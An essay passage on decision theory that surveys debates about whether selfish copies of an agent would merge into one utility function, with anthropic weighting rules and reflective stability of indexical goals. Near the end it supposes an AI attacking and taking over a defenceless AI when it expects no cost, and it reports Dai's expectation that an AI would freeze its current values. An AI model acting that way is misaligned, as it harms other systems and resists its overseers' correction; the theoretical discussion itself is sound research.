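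Skalse seems to have meant this last consequence as a reason for doubt. Caspar Oesterheld had accepted something close to it in 2017, when he argued that superrational agents with different values should all maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions. Suppose agent 1 wants trees and agent 2 wants wells. In a day, agent 1 can plant 1 tree or dig 3 wells, while agent 2 can plant 3 trees or dig 1 well. If each works only for its own goal, they get 1 tree and 1 well. If each maximises trees plus wells, they get 3 of each, which both prefer. Neither has to see what the other is doing, as long as each can rely on the other to reason the same way.

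They also need to use similar weights. If each counts its favourite good five times as heavily as the other's, agent 1 values its tree at 5 and the three wells at 3, so it plants the tree. Agent 2 digs one well for the same reason, and they again end up with one of each.

cousin_it answered Skalse that agents with identical source code will reason identically before they observe anything. The "acausal trade" then "barely feels like trade at all". The agent is only making its preferences updateless, as UDT already does with its plans. Trade between agents with different source code is much harder, he added, and "we can't even formalize" it yet.

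This is a good answer, and two points cousin_it didn't make also support it. The tree planter and the well digger have to agree on how many trees are worth one well. Their utility functions don't settle this, because multiplying all the values in one of them by ten changes the sum but not that agent's preferences. Selfish copies have a common scale, since both of their utility functions come from the same f(w, i). Differing beliefs can also complicate a merger. Andrew Critch has shown that when parties with different beliefs share control of one agent, fixed weights are generally not best for them. They expect to do better if the agent gives more weight over time to whichever party's beliefs predict events more accurately. Copies don't have this reason to vary the weights, because they start with the same beliefs.

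So Skalse was right that the incentive to merge is general, but copies have far fewer obstacles to overcome.

### What an agent needs in order to merge

Chris van Merwijk then raised three objections. An agent might be unable to change its source code without first processing observations, for instance because it has to reprogram itself with an external device. The agent might not know that it has copies. And for many plausible designs, changing the utility function would require a major change to the architecture.

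The problem with the external device is that an agent might learn which copy it is while finding it. Suppose the chooser in Dai's example has to look for a programming cable and learns from a sign on the way that it will be the one to choose. It now expects to lose a unit by merging. The other copy still wants both to merge, but it gains nothing from its own merging. Harmless observations, such as the colour of a cable that looks the same in both rooms, do not change the incentive. An agent that already followed UDT would stick to the original plan despite the sign, but it would not have needed the cable to do so.

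The objection that an agent may not know about its copies is weaker, because an agent that thinks copying is unlikely can still plan to be generous if it turns out to have a copy. The objection does hold against an agent that never considers the possibility or gives it zero probability.

Van Merwijk illustrated the problem with architecture by imagining two human sociopaths who wanted to adopt the average of their utility functions but could not do so without significantly changing their brains. He accepted that an agent following timeless decision theory, a forerunner of UDT devised by Eliezer Yudkowsky, could merge, but he expected that most future artificial general intelligences would not be such agents. He concluded that Skalse's point was still relevant despite cousin_it's comment.

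cousin_it conceded. He had been talking "mostly about idealized UDT agents, not humans". That is a large retreat from "very smart", because intelligence alone does not make an agent follow UDT or give it access to its own goals.

### Where the weights come from

cousin_it took the weights from the agent's prior of being this or that copy. When exactly two copies will exist and nothing distinguishes them beforehand, 1/2 each is the obvious choice. The difficulty comes when the number of copies is itself uncertain. cousin_it had written about this in June 2018, a few weeks before Skalse's post.

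In his game, an event happens at odds of 1:N, and if it does, the player becomes N² copies. The player chooses in advance to receive either a dollar for every copy if the event happens or one dollar if it doesn't. With N = 10, the event has a probability of 1/11 and produces 100 copies.

Two standard rules for reasoning about one's place among observers give different answers here. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) leaves each outcome with its ordinary probability and divides that probability equally among the copies in it. The odds are then 10 to 1 against copying, so the player should bet against the event. The self-indication assumption (SIA) multiplies each outcome's probability by the number of copies in it. The odds become 100 × 1/11 to 1 × 10/11, or 10 to 1 in favour of copying, so the player should bet on the event.

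Choosing between these rules amounts to choosing whom to care for. Multiplying by the number of copies gives the same bets as adding up all the copies' winnings, and dividing among them gives the same bets as averaging. Armstrong found the same correspondence for altruistic Sleeping Beauties. Those who add up welfare bet as SIA recommends, and those who average it within a group of copies bet as SSA recommends. A programmer who tells an agent to use "its prior of being each copy" has therefore not specified how much a world with many copies should count.

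cousin_it's suggestion was to use both rules, valuing each copy's welfare by the average of its SSA and SIA weights. In a single round with N = 10, the two bets are then equally good. If the game is repeated and the players keep their memories, an interesting pattern appears. A player who remembers being copied in five rounds out of eight bets on being copied again, whereas one who remembers being copied in three bets against it. The reason is that the first player's history is 100 times as probable under SIA as under SSA, so nearly all of the weight on that player's later copies comes from SIA. The player seems to learn from experience which rule is true, although its utility function never changes.

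cousin_it thought that one could build a "robustly selfish" agent in this way, by giving it a prior over different kinds of selfishness and letting it learn. But someone still has to choose the initial mixture. A player that started with 99.99% of its weight on SSA would need more than those five rounds out of eight to start betting on copying. Dai listed the question among the open problems of UDT in 2023. If approaches to such puzzles are really preferences, he asked, where are the preferences supposed to come from?

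Copies, at least, need not negotiate the answer. They run the same program, so they start with the same weights.

### Whether indexical goals survive reflection

cousin_it's argument belongs to an older dispute about whether an agent that could rewrite itself would keep an indexical goal. In his 2011 post, Dai described three ways to design a selfish agent:

1. The agent's utility depends on its own perceptions. AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learner that seeks to maximise the reward it perceives, works like this.
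2. The agent has a fixed utility function over states of the world, with a detailed description of that particular agent written into it at the start.
3. The agent begins by caring about everyone. Each time it makes an observation, it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

Dai judged that agents of the first and third designs would not endorse their own way of deciding, because both refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. When a commenter replied that counterfactual mugging might have no right answer, Dai offered the copying example as an easier objection to accept. It does not depend on a predictor or on a payoff in a world that never came about. Before the machine copies it, an egoist of the first design can see that its successor will make a choice the egoist doesn't want, so it has a reason to become a different kind of agent.

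The second design is stable, but Dai thought it could not explain human selfishness, because nobody is born with a detailed description of himself in his brain. A commenter objected that a pointer would be enough. A number that marks a position in a computer's files refers to different data on another computer, and a brain could refer to "this person" in a similar way. That explains how people can be selfish without a description, but it doesn't make their selfishness stable under copying, because such a pointer gives two copies different goals.

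If an agent of the third design realises that its values have been changing, it could freeze them by turning itself into an agent of the second design, with its present values written in permanently. Dai expected an AI to do this, since freezing serves whatever it values now. A human might instead regard the earlier changes as mistakes and go back to the values held before them. Someone who goes back to before the first observation is no longer selfish. Dai also considered keeping the "irrational" decision theory, perhaps because one values not deciding in an alien way. He did not know which option to recommend.

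Freezing and rewinding have the same result for cousin_it's agent, because it acts before its first observation. The results differ for copies that already know who they are. If those copies freeze their values, copy 1 will permanently pursue U₁ and copy 2 will permanently pursue U₂, and these goals conflict. The copies will also no longer have identical code, since each will contain a description of a different agent. They will be like Armstrong's two nationalists after each has replaced "my country" with the country's name. An agent that can rewrite itself will therefore adopt a merged goal only if it rewrites itself early enough or chooses to rewind.

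In a footnote to his 2017 paper, Armstrong also wrote that selfishness "is not a stable concept", because agents able to change their definition of it will be motivated to do so. His evidence was that the definition affects what a selfish Beauty will pay for the coupon in the earlier coin puzzle. The two possible women are here called Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and on heads each is assumed to be equally likely to be the one who exists.

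- A physically selfish Sleeping Beauty cares only about Sleeping Beauty, so she loses nothing in the world where only Snow White exists. Her expected value from buying at £x is ¼(−x) + ¼·0 + ½(1 − x) = ½ − ¾x, and she pays up to £2/3.
- A psychologically selfish one also cares about whichever woman exists on heads, because that woman is psychologically identical to her. She pays up to £0.50, like the selfish Beauties in the earlier puzzle.

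This shows that "selfish" is ambiguous, but not that an agent with one precise definition would want to switch to another. Armstrong gave no separate argument for that.

The ambiguity affects Dai's example. If the agent cares only about its original body and knows that the original will be the chooser, then both before and after the copying it wants the chooser to keep the 1 unit, so there is no conflict. The conflict returns if the agent doesn't know which body will get the choice. A policy of giving is then worth ½ · 2 = 1 to the original body, while a policy of keeping is worth ½ · 1 = ½. The agent therefore plans to give, but if it is later chosen, it wishes it hadn't.

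Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, argued most firmly against indexical goals in a 2023 reply to Dai. She wrote that it is always sensible to precommit to caring about one's copies, so failing to do so is a failure of rationality. She compared it to hyperbolic discounting, in which someone prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but changes his mind when the $100 is available today. In both cases, versions of the same agent disagree about what is valuable, and she thought rational agents should be able to settle this by internal negotiation.

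The comparison supports precommitting, but its implications are less clear for a copy that never precommitted and already knows it is the chooser. That copy would be giving up a unit for a benefit it can no longer receive. Its refusal is irrational only if it should act on what it preferred before the copying rather than what it prefers now, and an egoist can deny that.

Dai did not think that UDT had answered the question. In 2023 he wrote that it "solves" the problem of indexical values by implicitly assuming that the agent has none. A UDT agent's utility function takes only a state or history of the world as input, as in Skalse's definition, and every copy has the same function. Dai noted elsewhere that such a function can give the copies unequal weight, as long as the weights don't change with what the agent observes. cousin_it's idealised UDT agents therefore already shared a single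 utility function and had nothing to merge. cousin_it's argument applies only to an agent that starts out selfish and has a reason to become a UDT agent. Dai thought that humans do seem to have indexical values, and he called what to do about them a big open problem.

A commenter on Dai's 2023 post proposed a compromise in which every copy serves the original's interests. This arrangement is stable and amounts to a merged utility function with a weight of 1 on the original and 0 on everyone else. The commenter was unsure whether it still counted as indexical. A later copy would have to work for the original's benefit instead of its own, which does not seem like the kind of selfishness Skalse's example requires.

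### Caring about copies and cooperating with them

In another comment on Dai's 2023 post, someone questioned whether one can separate cooperation due to caring about others from cooperation due to a decision theory.

The comment was about a population in which most agents follow UDT or something like it, a few follow CDT, and nobody can tell which is which. Random pairs play one Prisoner's Dilemma. If 90% of a large population follows UDT and therefore cooperates, those agents average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points, while the CDT agents defect and average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. Dai found it puzzling that the supposedly better theory did worse. The commenter suggested that members of the larger group were handicapped by caring about their group, not by their decision theory. The commenter admitted that one could reply that they cooperate because they are smart enough to use the right theory, but wrote,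 "I'm having a hard time formalizing the difference".

In a symmetric game, it may indeed be impossible to tell an AI that cares about the other player from one that cooperates only for its own benefit, because both make the same moves. A reply in the thread pointed to a case where they would act differently, in which one AI can attack and take over another that can do nothing about it. An AI that cared about its victim would refrain, but one that cooperates only for its own benefit would attack if it expected no bad consequences for itself. Dai's copying example has the same structure, with a unit of pleasure at stake.

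cousin_it replied with a thought experiment in which even this difference would disappear. An agent has just woken up, has observed nothing about the world, and has its own utility function in a sealed envelope in front of it. Before opening the envelope, it can commit to cooperating with every other agent that is ever in the same position. This would probably raise total utility, and therefore each agent's expected utility. An agent that had made this commitment would not steal five dollars from a sleeping agent if the theft hurt the victim more than it helped the thief.

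This extends cousin_it's merger to agents with entirely different goals, and so accepts the consequence Skalse raised in 2018. But for copies of a selfish program, the envelope holds only the answer to "which copy am I?", which a program that has just started may not know. For unrelated agents, it holds everything they want. An agent whose goal is already written in its code would have to set aside what it knows about itself to make the same bargain, and it needs a reason to do so.
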